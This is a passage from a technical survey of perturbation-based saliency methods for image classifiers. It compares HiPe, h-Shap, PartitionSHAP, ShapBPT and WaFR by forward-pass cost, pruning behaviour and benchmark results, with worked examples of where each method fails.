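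Pan and colleagues report that FastSHAP was too slow for them to train on all of ImageNet. They also criticise it for relying on "pseudo-labels" from SHAP, meaning that it learns to copy another method's maps. This does not match the training procedure, which compares sums of predicted weights with scores. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) also describes FastSHAP as training on a weighted least-squares loss. The criticism fits CXPlain better. CXPlain, another learned explainer in Jethani and colleagues' tests, first computes a set of explanations and then trains a network to reproduce them.

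The three methods differ most in what their networks learn and in whether they still consult the base model:

| | RExL | FEX | FastSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the network | The next cell to hide | A probability for each patch | A Shapley value for each region |
| Base-model passes per map | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Time per map | 1.5–1.9 s | 7 ms | 2.4 ms |

The times come from different graphics processors and test set-ups, so only the large gap between RExL and the other two is meaningful.

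### Does the map still describe the base model?

Cooper and colleagues object to trained explainers in general. They argue that a second model roughly doubles the work of choosing an architecture and settings, and that its explanations are "fundamentally divorced from the model in question". A developer can also keep adjusting such an explainer until the maps look sensible to people, even if the base model relies on something else.

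The objection applies most clearly to FEX and FastSHAP. Replacing the base model with a different classifier after training would not change the maps either method produces. FastSHAP with a surrogate is further removed, because it learns to explain an imitation of the base model. Both methods do learn from the base model's outputs, but how well their maps reflect the model depends on how well the explainer generalises to images it has not seen. For example, if an unusual watermark on a photograph of a dog fooled the base model, an explainer that had never seen such a watermark might still highlight the dog.

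RExL is less exposed to this objection because it calculates every map from score drops that it has just measured on the base model. A badly trained agent may hide the cells in a poor order, but the drops are still real measurements. This fully answers the objection only when λ = 0, where each cell's weight is its own drop. When λ = 1, the setting used for the published results, the measured drops determine the total credit, but the agent's order determines which cells share it.

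A user of FEX or FastSHAP can check individual maps by hiding the highest-rated regions and running the base model again. A full deletion curve takes about twice as many passes as making a map with RExL, but one pass is enough to see whether hiding the top region lowers the score.

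## Hierarchical Perturbation: from large regions to small ones

Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe) first hides large regions of the image, then hides smaller patches only within the regions whose removal lowered the score. If hiding a large patch of sky does not change the score, HiPe runs no passes on the smaller patches inside it. Dropping a region from the search this way is called pruning. HiPe needs neither a trained agent nor a separate round for each region.

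Cooper and colleagues proposed HiPe in 2021 to address two weaknesses of earlier methods. With occlusion, the user has to guess a patch size, and in RISE, many of the random masks either test parts of the image that don't matter or nearly duplicate other masks.

### The algorithm

HiPe divides the image into a grid of d by d cells. The starting value is the base-2 logarithm of the image's shorter side in pixels, rounded up:

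d = ⌈log₂(shorter side)⌉

This gives d = 8 for an image of 224 or 256 pixels. With x and f as before and s for the saliency map, the search runs as follows:

1. Set s to zero everywhere and score the intact image.
2. List every window of 2 by 2 neighbouring cells. Adjacent windows overlap by half.
3. Calculate the threshold, which is halfway between the lowest and the highest value in s. Keep each window in which s reaches the threshold at one or more pixels, and prune the rest.
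4. For each remaining window, replace all its pixels with their average colour, run the base model on the result x′ and calculate the score drop f(x) − f(x′).
5. If the drop is positive, add it to s at every pixel in the window.
6. Double d and return to step 2, until the cells reach a minimum size.

In the first pass through the list, s is zero everywhere, so the threshold is also zero and every window stays.

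The windows overlap so that one window can cover a feature that lies across the border between two cells. Without the overlap, each window might hide only half of a dog's eye. The threshold adapts to each image because it depends on the map's own values. Cooper and colleagues use the mid-range rather than the mean because a single very high value raises the mid-range sharply, which narrows the search quickly when only a small part of the image matters.

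They tested both thresholds on artificial images of 256 by 256 pixels, each with one blurred bright spot 4 or 32 pixels wide. The model added up the pixel values. The two thresholds gave similar maps, but the mid-range threshold needed fewer masks, and both versions located the spot better than RISE did with 8,000 masks. A sum is an easy case for HiPe, though, because every pixel contributes separately. The test must also have used a different fill from the one in step 4, since replacing pixels with their average leaves their sum unchanged.

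On photographs, filling the window with its average colour scored about 1% better in the pointing game than filling it with zero or a blur. Smooth-edged masks like those of RISE made the results slightly worse. However, a window that already has a single colour looks the same after it is filled with its average, so HiPe cannot detect that a model relies on, say, an area of plain blue sky.

The published formula for step 5 is confusing. It multiplies the drop by |M − 1|, where M is the mask. That is correct if M is 0 in the hidden window and 1 elsewhere, the convention in the formulas for RISE. But when Cooper and colleagues select the windows, they define M the other way round, with ones in the part to be hidden. Anyone who combined the two definitions literally would add each drop to the whole image except the window, which turns the map into its negative. With W equal to 1 inside the window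 and 0 outside, the intended update is:

s ← s + max(0, f(x) − f(x′)) · W

The maximum in this formula discards negative drops, so the wall in the dog photograph would get zero instead of −0.02.

### A 256-pixel image, level by level

On a grid of d by d cells, a window of 2 by 2 cells has d − 1 positions in each direction. The number of windows at each level is therefore:

windows = (d − 1)²

Suppose that the model relies only on one small target, such as a bird in an empty sky, and that every window hiding the bird lowers the score by 0.10, whatever the window's size.

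| Level | Grid | Window side (pixels) | Masks without pruning | Masks for one small target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 8 | 64 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 32 | 225 | 33 |
| 3 | 32 × 32 | 16 | 961 | 37 |
| 4 | 64 × 64 | 8 | 3,969 | 69–77 |
| Total | | | 5,204 | 188–196 |

The count of 33 at the second level follows from the map after the first. If the bird lies inside one cell away from the edge, four windows cover it. All four include the bird's cell, two of them include each cell beside, above or below it, and one includes each diagonal neighbour. Adding up the drops gives these values around the bird:

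| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Bird's row | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Below | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The rest of the map is zero, so the threshold is 0.20. Five cells reach it and form a cross. On the finer grid, each bar of the cross is six cells long and two wide, and a window can overlap it in 7 × 3 = 21 positions. The bars share nine of these positions, so 21 + 21 − 9 = 33 windows remain.

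This assumes that the bird's cell is at least two cells from the edge and that the four drops are exactly equal. In a real photograph, the drops would differ a little because each window also hides different surroundings. The cells above and below the bird then no longer tie at the threshold, and only one of them passes. The same happens with the cells to the left and right, which leaves 21 or 25 windows.

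Without pruning, testing all four levels takes 5,204 masks, 31% more than testing the finest level alone. Pruning reduces this to fewer than 200 masks when the target is small, but it saves much less if evidence is spread across the whole image.

The saving also shrinks if small windows hide too little to affect the score. A classifier may recognise a dog when a 64-pixel window hides part of the face, and fail only when a larger part is hidden. Suppose the first-level windows lower the score as before but none of the smaller ones do. The map then stops changing, and the search keeps testing ever smaller windows over the whole cross. This takes 49 + 33 + 105 + 369 = 556 masks, and the last 507 add nothing to the map.

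### What the values in the map mean

In an occlusion map with separate patches, each value is one score drop. A value in a HiPe map is a sum of up to four drops per level, and HiPe stops adding to a region's value once it prunes the region. For example, if hiding a second bird, far from the first, lowers the score by 0.04, that bird has a value of 0.16 after the first level. This is below the threshold of 0.20, so HiPe prunes it. The first bird finishes with 1.60 after four levels. It therefore looks ten times as important as the second, although hiding it lowers the score only two and a half times as much. As with LiMA, the deletion and insertion scores would not reveal this distortion.

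The printed formulas also bias the saliency map towards the middle of the image. A corner cell lies in only one window, a cell along the edge in two, and any other cell in four, but HiPe adds up the drops without allowing for this. If each window that covers a bird causes a drop of 0.10, a bird in a corner cell would get 0.10 and one in the middle 0.40. With a threshold of 0.20, HiPe would prune the corner. Dividing each cell's total by its number of windows would correct this without running the model again.

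### When the search stops

The size of the last windows is unclear from the paper. Cooper and colleagues write that HiPe doubles d and repeats the steps while d is at most a quarter of the shorter side. For a 256-pixel image, the limit is d = 64, which gives windows of 8 pixels, as in the table above. But they also describe the smallest window as 4 by 4 pixels, which would require d = 128 and up to 16,129 more masks.

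The two statements agree if the program compares d with the limit before doubling it rather than after. The paper's test of HiPe on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset fits this version better. The images are 28 pixels wide, the starting grid has 5 by 5 cells and the limit is 7, so a check after doubling would end the search at windows of about 10 pixels. The published maps pick out individual curves of a digit, which seems too fine for such windows, unless the digits were enlarged first.

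HiPe goes through every level, even after the small windows have stopped having any effect. A further condition ends the search if no window reaches the threshold, but it is never met because the highest value in the map is always at or above the halfway point, so the window that contains it always stays. If no first-level window lowers the score, the map remains zero everywhere, every window ties with the threshold, and HiPe prunes nothing.

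A 224-pixel image gets one level fewer than a 256-pixel image because the fourth grid would have 64 cells per side, which exceeds the smaller image's limit of 56. The maximum is 1,235 masks when the limit is checked after doubling, and the last windows are 14 pixels wide.

### One round per level

HiPe chooses all the windows for a level from the map produced by the previous level. The model can process these windows together, because none of them depends on the result of another. The next level can't start until they are finished, because the new drops can change which windows reach the threshold. Each level is one sequential round, so a 256-pixel image takes four rounds with windows down to 8 pixels. RExL needs 49 rounds on its 7 by 7 grid, and greedy search needs 50 to rank 50 regions.

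On a processor that holds 64 images at once, the example with one bird takes five batches, one for each of the first three levels and two for the last. RISE with 8,000 masks takes 125 batches. HiPe uses about 41 times fewer passes but only 25 times fewer batches, because several of its batches are partly empty.

RISE can make maps for several classes from the same passes. HiPe can share only the passes at its first level, because the windows it keeps after that depend on which regions lower the chosen class's score. To check that HiPe responds to the choice of class, Cooper and colleagues made maps for all ten digit classes on MNIST, using a small network that was 97% accurate. The maps differed as expected. On a picture of a zero, the map for class 0 covered the whole ring, while the map for class 9 showed the upper curve, which the two digits share.

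### Speed on photographs

The main test used a ResNet50 classifier and photographs from the COCO 2014 validation set and the VOC 2007 test set. Cooper and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 random samples, with one random class per sample. They used an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2060 graphics processor and ran the other methods from TorchRay, a library of explanation methods, at its default settings.

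| Method | Seconds per map, COCO | Seconds per map, VOC |
|---|---|---|
| HiPe | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| RISE | 25.87 | 23.61 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 0.03 |

HiPe was 25 to 28 times faster than RISE and about 56 times faster than Extremal Perturbation. If RISE used 8,000 masks, each of its passes took about 3 milliseconds. At the same speed, HiPe would have made roughly 300 passes per map, so pruning evidently removed most of the windows.

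HiPe's speed-up over RISE depends on how many masks RISE uses. With 1,000 masks, RISE would take about 3 seconds, and HiPe would be only three or four times faster. Sakowicz's measurements suggest that RISE would lose little accuracy in the pointing game at that setting. With only 300 masks, as many as HiPe seems to use, RISE's maps would be much noisier. HiPe would probably still do better if both methods used the same amount of computation, but Cooper and colleagues did not test this.

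The difference between HiPe and RISE is also smaller when a user needs maps for many classes of one image. If HiPe takes 300 passes for a class, about 250 of them come after the first level, which is shared across classes. With more than about 32 classes, RISE with 8,000 masks needs fewer passes in total.

### Are the maps as good?

Cooper and colleagues claim "competitive or superior quality" compared with other methods that do not depend on the model's architecture. Their pointing-game results, in per cent, cover all the photographs and a subset that the benchmark classes as difficult:

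| Method | COCO, all | COCO, difficult | VOC, all | VOC, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPe | 54.6 | 49.6 | 85.6 | 75.1 |
| RISE | 55.6 | – | 88.9 | – |
| Extremal Perturbation | 55.7 | 46.9 | 86.3 | 73.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 57.3 | 52.3 | 90.4 | 82.3 |

Cooper and colleagues measured only the HiPe accuracies themselves. They copied the RISE figures from Petsiuk and colleagues, who did not report the difficult subset, and the other accuracies from work by Fong and Vedaldi. Differences in code or image preparation may therefore explain some of the gaps. HiPe is 1.0 points behind the copied RISE scores on COCO and 3.3 points behind on VOC, but only 0.1 and 0.8 points behind the RISE scores that Fel and colleagues reported, also with ResNet50.

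For the insertion and deletion scores, Cooper and colleagues used 1,000 random samples:

| Method | Insertion, COCO | Deletion, COCO | Insertion, VOC | Deletion, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPe | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| RISE | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

HiPe ranks first on insertion among the nine methods tested on COCO and ties with Grad-CAM for first on VOC. On deletion, it ranks seventh on COCO and sixth on VOC.

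The claim of equal quality holds against Extremal Perturbation. HiPe is better on insertion, deletion and the difficult photographs, and about one point worse on the full sets. Compared with RISE, it is 0.02 to 0.03 better on insertion but 0.03 worse on deletion, and it does worse in the pointing game. HiPe can fairly be described as about as good, with different strengths, but as superior only on insertion.

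Cooper and colleagues attribute RISE's lower insertion score to its random masks, but random noise would not explain why RISE does better on deletion with the same maps. The values each method uses to replace masked pixels may be part of the reason. The insertion test starts from a blurred image, which resembles the average colours HiPe uses, while the deletion test sets pixels to zero, which resembles the areas RISE's masks darken.

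Unlike RISE, HiPe involves no random choices, so two runs on the same image with the same model give the same map. But the placement of its fixed grid is arbitrary. Moving the image a few pixels to one side changes which parts fall into the same cell, which can change which windows are kept.

The comparison leaves out plain occlusion. HiPe's first level is itself an occlusion test, with 64-pixel squares at 32-pixel steps on a 256-pixel image, and takes only 50 passes, including one on the intact image. Without a score for that level alone, we can't tell how much the other 250 or so passes improve the map.

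The finer levels should help most with small objects. In one photograph, only HiPe, Grad-CAM and one other gradient-based method highlighted a fork for the class "fork". RISE and Extremal Perturbation missed it, and Cooper and colleagues suspect this is because those methods' settings fix the size of the features they can find. Cooper and colleagues chose this photograph to show how much the methods can disagree, so it does not indicate how often HiPe succeeds where the others fail. They also apply HiPe to scanned biopsy slides, which are much larger than these photographs.

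If the user has access to the model's internals, Grad-CAM is the better choice for a case like this one. It is about 30 times faster than HiPe, scores higher in every pointing-game column and does better on deletion, and its insertion score is nearly the same. HiPe is mainly useful for closed models, or where Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse.

### Inputs other than images

The search only requires that neighbouring parts of the input be related. Cooper and colleagues suggest also using it for time series, video and graphs, but test only a model that adds up the numbers in an artificial table. In a spreadsheet whose columns are in no particular order, a window over neighbouring columns would group unrelated facts, leaving little basis for pruning.

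*Why did ChatGPT say that* introduces PIZZA, a tool that offers hierarchical perturbation for prompts to language models, and also describes the simpler option of changing one word or token at a time. PIZZA deletes tokens or replaces them with others, and measures how much less probable the model's original answer becomes or how far the answer's meaning shifts.

Pruning matters even more for text than for images. Halving the size of the windows along a line of text only doubles their number, so the coarse levels make up a larger share of the total. Without pruning, all the levels together take about twice as many queries as the finest one, compared with a third more for images. The method therefore saves the most queries on a long prompt in which a few words determine the answer. If most of the words matter, testing them one by one would take fewer queries.

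### When either of two cues is enough

HiPe, like occlusion, hides only one window at a time, so it can miss evidence that has a substitute elsewhere in the image. Suppose the two dogs on the lawn are now in distant cells, and the score is 0.9 if either dog is visible and 0.1 if neither is. No first-level window covers both dogs, so the score doesn't drop when any one window is hidden.

If nothing else in the image affects the score, the map stays blank, which at least makes the failure obvious. In this case HiPe prunes nothing, for the reason given above, and tests all 5,204 masks without finding either dog.

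A small additional effect makes the map more misleading. Suppose a red ball on the lawn contributes 0.02 to the score, so hiding it lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.88. The cell with the ball gets 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, and the threshold becomes 0.04. HiPe then prunes both dogs and examines the ball in increasingly fine detail, and the final map shows the ball as the only evidence for "dog".

RISE can find the dogs because its masks sometimes hide both at once. With each cell visible half the time, a mask that shows the first dog always scores 0.9, whatever happens to the second. A mask that shows some irrelevant cell still has a one in four chance of hiding both dogs, so its average score is:

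0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

| Cell | HiPe after level 1, dogs only | RISE, dogs only | HiPe after level 1, with ball | RISE, with ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either dog | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Ball | – | – | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Rest of the lawn | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.69 |

The difference of 0.20 between the dogs and the lawn is large enough to detect despite considerable noise. With only 100 masks, the typical error for a cell on the lawn is about 0.05.

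Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that HiPe misses cases in which two separate features matter more in combination than the sum of their individual effects. They give the example of a microwave and an oven in the same kitchen, where hiding both might change the prediction by more than the two separate changes added together. They note that RISE captures such combinations if it has enough masks, and that Extremal Perturbation does if it runs for long enough. HiPe handles the opposite case, in which the model needs both dogs, because hiding either one lowers the score and both get a high value.

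HiPe can prune both cues even when they are not perfect substitutes for each other. Suppose the score is 0.90 with both dogs visible, 0.80 with one and 0.10 with neither, and hiding a dog basket elsewhere in the image lowers the score by 0.25. After the first level, each dog has a value of 0.40 and the basket has a value of 1.00. The threshold is about 0.50, so HiPe drops both dogs, although hiding them together would lower the score by 0.80.

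A single large object can cause the same difficulty. The largest window on a 256-pixel image covers one sixteenth of the area. If a dog fills the photograph, the classifier may still recognise it from the legs when a window hides the face, and vice versa. Each window then lowers the classifier's score only slightly, and minor differences between these drops determine which regions HiPe searches next. The artificial test with bright spots did not cover this case, because both spots were narrower than the largest window and, in a sum, one part cannot make up for the loss of another.

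If the two cues are close enough for one first-level window to cover both, HiPe does find them. But windows too small to hide both produce no further drops, so the map cannot show where within the large window the evidence lies.

Starting with larger windows would help with large objects and with cues that are near each other. For distant cues, the method would have to hide two windows at once. Testing every pair of windows at the first level would take 49 × 48 / 2 = 1,176 passes, about four times as many as HiPe seems to use for a whole map. Later hierarchical methods are designed to handle distant cues with less computation.

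## Later hierarchical methods: Shapley splits and quadtree search

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) introduces h-Shap, which cuts the image into four regions, tests every combination of the four, and repeats this inside the regions that matter. It can find the distant, interchangeable cues that HiPe misses, without testing every pair of windows.

### Every combination of four quadrants

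h-Shap rates each quadrant by its Shapley value, the quantity that KernelSHAP estimates from a sample of masks. With n regions and f(S) for the score when only the regions in S are visible, the exact formula is:

Shapley value of region i = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( f(S with i) − f(S) )

The sum covers all sets S of regions that exclude region i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The fraction in square brackets is the share of all orders in which exactly the regions in S appear before region i. Four quadrants have only 2^4 = 16 subsets, so 16 forward passes give the exact values for all four quadrants.

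The Shapley values for the dog photograph can be computed from the scores given earlier for all 16 sets. The head adds 0.54 to the score if it appears first, an average of 0.583 if second and 0.603 if third, and 0.60 if last. Its Shapley value is the mean of these four numbers, 0.582. The Shapley values of the body, grass and wall are 0.240, 0.048 and 0.010.

The whole search runs as follows:

1. Cut the image into four quadrants and compute their Shapley values.
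2. Prune every quadrant whose value does not exceed a threshold.
3. Cut each remaining quadrant into four, hide everything outside it, and compute the Shapley values of the new pieces.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the pieces reach a minimum size. In the map, all surviving pieces get the same value and the rest of the image gets zero.

Hidden pixels take the average value from the training images. In each split after the first, two of the 16 masks repeat earlier ones, because the search has already scored the fully hidden image and the image with only the current quadrant visible. A program that stores its scores therefore needs only 14 new passes for each later split.

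With the two dogs in distant quadrants, the score is 0.9 if either dog is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Each dog appears first in half of the orders, where it raises the score by 0.8, and adds nothing in the rest. Each dog's quadrant therefore gets 0.4 and the empty quadrants get 0, so the search continues in both dogs' quadrants. At the next level, h-Shap searches each of these quadrants with the other dog hidden, so the piece that contains the remaining dog gets the full 0.8.

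### What h-Shap assumes

If the image has n pieces of the minimum size and k of them are relevant, the cost is at most:

forward passes ≤ 16 · k · log₄(n)

At each level, a relevant piece lies inside one region, and splitting that region takes 16 passes. An image of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels with pieces 8 pixels wide has ten levels, so finding a single relevant piece takes at most 160 passes.

The bound relies on an assumption from multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a whole collection of items. A blood smear, for example, counts as infected if at least one cell is infected. h-Shap assumes that the model's output is positive exactly when the visible part contains at least one piece that is sufficient on its own. All relevant pieces then have the same Shapley value and all others have exactly zero, so pruning removes no relevant pieces.

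Under this assumption, the uniform map matches the exact Shapley values if the search continues down to single pixels. If it stops at larger pieces, the map also highlights some irrelevant pixels. The cosine similarity between the two maps, which is 1 for identical patterns, is then the square root of the share of highlighted pixels that are relevant. If a quarter are relevant, the similarity is 0.5.

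A model whose score rises only when both dogs are visible violates the assumption. The first split still gives each dog a value of 0.4. When h-Shap then splits one dog's quadrant, it hides the other dog, so no part of the quadrant can raise the score. Every part gets a value of zero, and the search ends without finding either dog.

The same problem occurs with a single object when the pieces are too small. On blood smears, Teneggi and colleagues found that the map broke down with pieces of 5 by 5 pixels, because the model could not recognise a cell from such a small part. They suggest trying a series of decreasing sizes. For objects that cross the border between quadrants, they suggest averaging maps from several shifted versions of the image, which multiplies the number of passes through the model.

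The pruning threshold is also hard to choose. With a threshold of zero, h-Shap would split the wall in the dog photograph because its value, 0.010, is above zero. If the search prunes nothing, it makes (n − 1)/3 splits and uses more than five times as many passes as occlusion with the same pieces. Teneggi and colleagues therefore also use a relative threshold, the 70th percentile of the values at each level.

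This relative threshold can still lose one of the two dogs. Suppose they get 0.41 and 0.39 instead of 0.4 each. With the interpolation that most software uses for percentiles, the threshold for the values 0, 0, 0.39 and 0.41 is 0.392, so h-Shap prunes the dog with 0.39.

Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on three tasks that suit its assumption: detecting a cross among other shapes, an infected cell in a blood smear and a green traffic light in a street scene. The h-Shap maps matched the known positions of these objects more closely than maps from the other Shapley-based methods did, and h-Shap was 10 to 100 times faster than those methods. Only Grad-CAM took less time. These tests do not cover classifiers that need several parts together, such as the head and coat of a particular dog breed.

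### Owen values on a tree of halves

PartitionSHAP, part of the SHAP software library, avoids the problem with models that need both dogs. It cuts the image in half along its longer side, then cuts each half the same way. For each region it computes an Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to teams. The method adds or removes other teams only as a whole, so it has fewer combinations to test.

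Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write the Owen value on a tree of halves as a rule that applies again at every split:

Ω(Q, T) = ½ · Ω(Q with T₂, T₁) + ½ · Ω(Q, T₁)

Here T is the region to split, T₁ is the half that contains the pixel of interest, T₂ is the other half, and Q is whatever is visible outside T. The formula averages over two cases, one with T₂ visible and one with it hidden. When the splitting ends, Ω is the rise in score from adding the last region to Q, shared equally among the region's pixels.

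The dog photograph can be split into top and bottom halves, and each half into left and right. The head's gain is 0.54 with nothing else visible, 0.64 with the body, 0.57 with the grass and wall, and 0.60 with all three. The average is 0.588, close to the head's Shapley value of 0.582. For the other three regions, the average differs from the Shapley value by at most 0.005. The calculation needs only 12 of the 16 scores because it never combines just part of the top with just part of the bottom.

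The saving is much larger with more regions. Exact Shapley values for 64 regions would take 2^64 passes, and Owen values on a balanced tree take 2,732. But every split doubles the number of contexts, meaning the combinations of visible and hidden regions around the one under test:

passes to isolate one region after d splits = 2^(d+1)

passes for all 2^d regions = 2 + 2 · (4^d − 1)/3

With these extra contexts, the method can find the dogs under either rule. The table covers the case where the dogs are far apart and nothing else affects the score.

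| Method | Image outside the region being split | Either dog is enough | Both dogs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPe | Always visible | Misses both | Finds both |
| h-Shap | Always hidden | Finds both | Loses both after the first split |
| PartitionSHAP | Visible in some tests, hidden in others | Finds both | Finds both |

With enough passes, PartitionSHAP assigns each dog a total of 0.4 under both rules, so its map cannot tell them apart, like KernelSHAP's.

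In practice, the user sets a budget of passes, and the algorithm repeatedly splits the region with the largest total value, using two passes per split, until the budget runs out. Because the algorithm chooses each split using the latest values, a budget of 500 passes requires about 250 sequential rounds, unless the program splits several regions at once.

### Trees that follow the image

A fixed cut through the middle of the image may divide a dog between two halves, and the search then needs further splits to separate both parts from the background. ShapBPT uses the same Owen values but chooses the regions by colour and shape. It builds a binary partition tree as follows:

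1. Treat every pixel as a region.
2. Merge the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance.
3. Repeat until one region covers the image. The last merge becomes the first split of the search.

The distance depends on the region that the merge would create:

distance = (colour range)² · area · √perimeter

The squared colour range is the sum of the squared ranges of the colour channels. This factor favours merging regions of similar colour, and the area factor keeps the tree roughly balanced. Building the tree requires no forward passes. If the dog separates from the background after four splits instead of eight, isolating it takes 32 passes instead of 512.

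ShapBPT can keep splitting a region, down to single pixels if the budget allows, whereas LIME fixes its superpixels before the first pass. Its advantage depends on how well the borders in the tree match the evidence the model uses. For example, a white dog on snow may stay in the same region as its background until late in the search.

Rashid and colleagues report that ShapBPT needs fewer passes to locate objects than the fixed halves do, and that the 20 participants in a user study preferred its maps. People may prefer a map because it follows an object's outline, even if the model relies on only part of the object.

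The tree also uses a lot of memory on very large images. Danese and colleagues found that ShapBPT used 5.3 GiB of memory and took 364 seconds on an image of 16 million pixels. They estimate that a complete tissue slide would need 1.8 terabytes.

*Reasoning with trees* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2024) combines a similar tree with plain occlusion. The method hides each region above a minimum size, one at a time, so it can run all passes in one round but does no pruning. Small regions then inherit importance from the larger ones around them. In a photograph of a dog and its owner, the dog's eyes gain importance from the dog's face, while the owner's eyes do not. Some versions build the tree from gradient maps, so they need access to the model's internals.

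### WaFR: a search followed by a regression

Danese and colleagues return to hiding one region at a time, which takes fewer passes than h-Shap's 16 per split, and use random masks to rank whatever the search leaves out. Their method is called WaFR, short for Wavelet Find-and-Refine. For images no larger than the model's normal input, it uses only the regression on 1,023 masks. For larger images, it runs these steps:

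1. Score the intact image. Divide it into a 4 by 4 grid and hide each of the 16 squares in turn.
2. Find the largest change in score at this level, whether up or down. Keep every square whose own change is more than 0.25 times as large.
3. Cut each of these squares into four and hide the new squares one at a time. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the squares are at most 8 pixels wide or the search reaches its limit of 1,921 passes.
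4. Divide the image into 16 by 16 patches, score 127 random masks, and fit an equation with one weight per patch.
5. Rank the small squares with positive search values first, then rank all other pixels by the regression.

Repeated splitting into four produces a quadtree. In every mask, a hidden pixel takes the average colour of its patch in the 16 by 16 grid, so the coarse content of the image stays visible.

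The threshold in step 2 prunes less readily than HiPe's. In the earlier example with a dog basket, HiPe prunes both dogs. Hiding either dog lowers the score by 0.10, which is above WaFR's threshold of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so WaFR keeps both.

WaFR calculates a pixel's search value by adding up the positive score drops of all tested square regions that contain it. It divides each drop by the square of the region's area and halves the weight for each level above the smallest regions. If hiding a region and hiding the quarter of it that contains the target cause the same drop, the quarter counts 32 times as much, so the smallest regions largely determine the order.

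The regression in step 4 has 256 weights but only 127 masks, so many sets of weights would fit the scores equally well. Danese and colleagues choose among them with a Lasso penalty. Besides single patches, they include Haar wavelets in the regression. These are patterns that contrast neighbouring blocks of patches, and a few of them can describe a large area where every patch has a similar effect.

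### How WaFR's cost grows with the image

The first level takes 17 passes, including the one on the intact image, and each square that the search splits takes four more. If k is the largest number of squares split at any level and ℓ is the number of further levels, then:

passes in the search ≤ 17 + 4kℓ

On an image of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels, the first squares are 2,048 pixels wide, and halving them eight times reduces them to 8 pixels. With one split per level, the search takes 17 + 4 × 1 × 8 = 49 passes. The regression raises the total to 176 passes. The table compares this with the other methods for one small target that fits inside a single 8-pixel square.

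| Method | Forward passes | Sequential rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1,048,577 | 1 |
| PartitionSHAP, all contexts | 2,097,152 | 20 |
| h-Shap | 160 | 10 |
| WaFR, search only | 49 | 9 |
| WaFR with regression | 176 | 9 |

The PartitionSHAP figure assumes that the algorithm computes the target's Owen value in every context, but a realistic budget covers only a tiny fraction of those contexts. The regression adds no rounds to WaFR because its masks do not depend on the search, so the model can evaluate them together with the first level.

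Danese and colleagues used artificial scenes to test how the number of passes grows with image size. Each scene contained a checkerboard target among squares with other patterns, and the models had to detect the target. WaFR needed an average of 168 passes at 256 pixels per side and between 188 and 222 at 8,192 pixels per side, an increase of at most about a third for 1,024 times as many pixels. At every size, the highest point of the map lay on the target in at least 99.5% of the scenes.

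Each doubling of the side added 4.7 passes on average, close to the four that the formula gives for k = 1. These totals, minus the 127 regression masks and the first 17 passes, imply roughly two splits per level. The test conditions favoured the search, because Danese and colleagues used only scenes in which removing the target clearly changed the model's answer.

The number of targets matters much more than the size of the image. With a model that averages the scores of all visible targets, the passes rose as follows:

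| Image side (pixels) | 1 target | 16 targets | Extra passes per added target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 178 | 585 | 27 |
| 8,192 | 201 | 772 | 38 |

The search found at least 95% of these targets. It also worked for a model whose score was the lowest of the individual target scores, so hiding any target could change the score. With 16 targets, WaFR found 98.8% of them in 591 passes.

WaFR needed a median of 176 passes on tissue slides with up to 5.5 billion pixels. The search stopped at the 224-pixel patches that the slide classifier processes, so it had fewer levels than a search down to 8-pixel squares.

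Running time can still grow with image size when the number of passes is nearly constant, because each pass on a larger image takes longer. In two timed examples, WaFR took 1.10 seconds at 4,096 pixels per side and 5.20 seconds at 8,192, although the larger image needed fewer passes. On slides, it took a median of 16 minutes when the classifier had to reprocess altered patches. With stored patch features, it took about one second, after 37 seconds of preparation per slide.

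### Removing parts of WaFR

Danese and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. They ran these tests on the artificial scenes, photographs of faulty products from the VisA dataset, and ten slides with tumours.

| Version | Pointing game, artificial scenes | Share of map on the defect, VisA | AUROC, VisA | AUROC, slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full WaFR | 0.997 | 0.668 | 0.916 | 0.947 |
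| Without the quadtree | 0.665 | 0.246 | 0.901 | 0.938 |
| Without the regression | 0.997 | 0.664 | 0.796 | 0.906 |

The share of the map on the defect counts only positive values and uses a box to mark the defect. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen point inside the annotated area ranks above one outside it. On VisA, the outside points come only from the surrounding area.

Without the quadtree, the map still ranks the right area fairly high but often misses the exact position. On the slides, the pointing game score fell from 1.000 to 0.600, while AUROC hardly changed. Removing the regression leaves the highest point in place but makes the rest of the ranking worse. A user who only needs to locate the strongest evidence could skip the regression and save 127 passes.

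WaFR gives negative values to everything outside the small squares the search selects, which helps it on a measure that counts only positive values, but this accounts for little of the quadtree's advantage. In a separate comparison on VisA, keeping the regression's values outside these squares lowered the share from 0.648 to 0.620, while the regression alone reached 0.187.

The fill also affects the number of passes. On VisA, the search needed an average of 143 passes with constant grey and 98 with the local average colour. Grey removes a region's colour along with its details, so more of the large squares change the score enough to exceed the threshold.

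### What WaFR still misses

Interchangeable cues remain a problem, as they are for HiPe. If either of the two dogs is enough and nothing else affects the score, the search stops after 17 passes, so the regression has to produce the entire map. Its random masks can reveal the dogs, as RISE's do, but only at patch resolution. A red ball with a small effect of its own would mislead the search, as it does HiPe.

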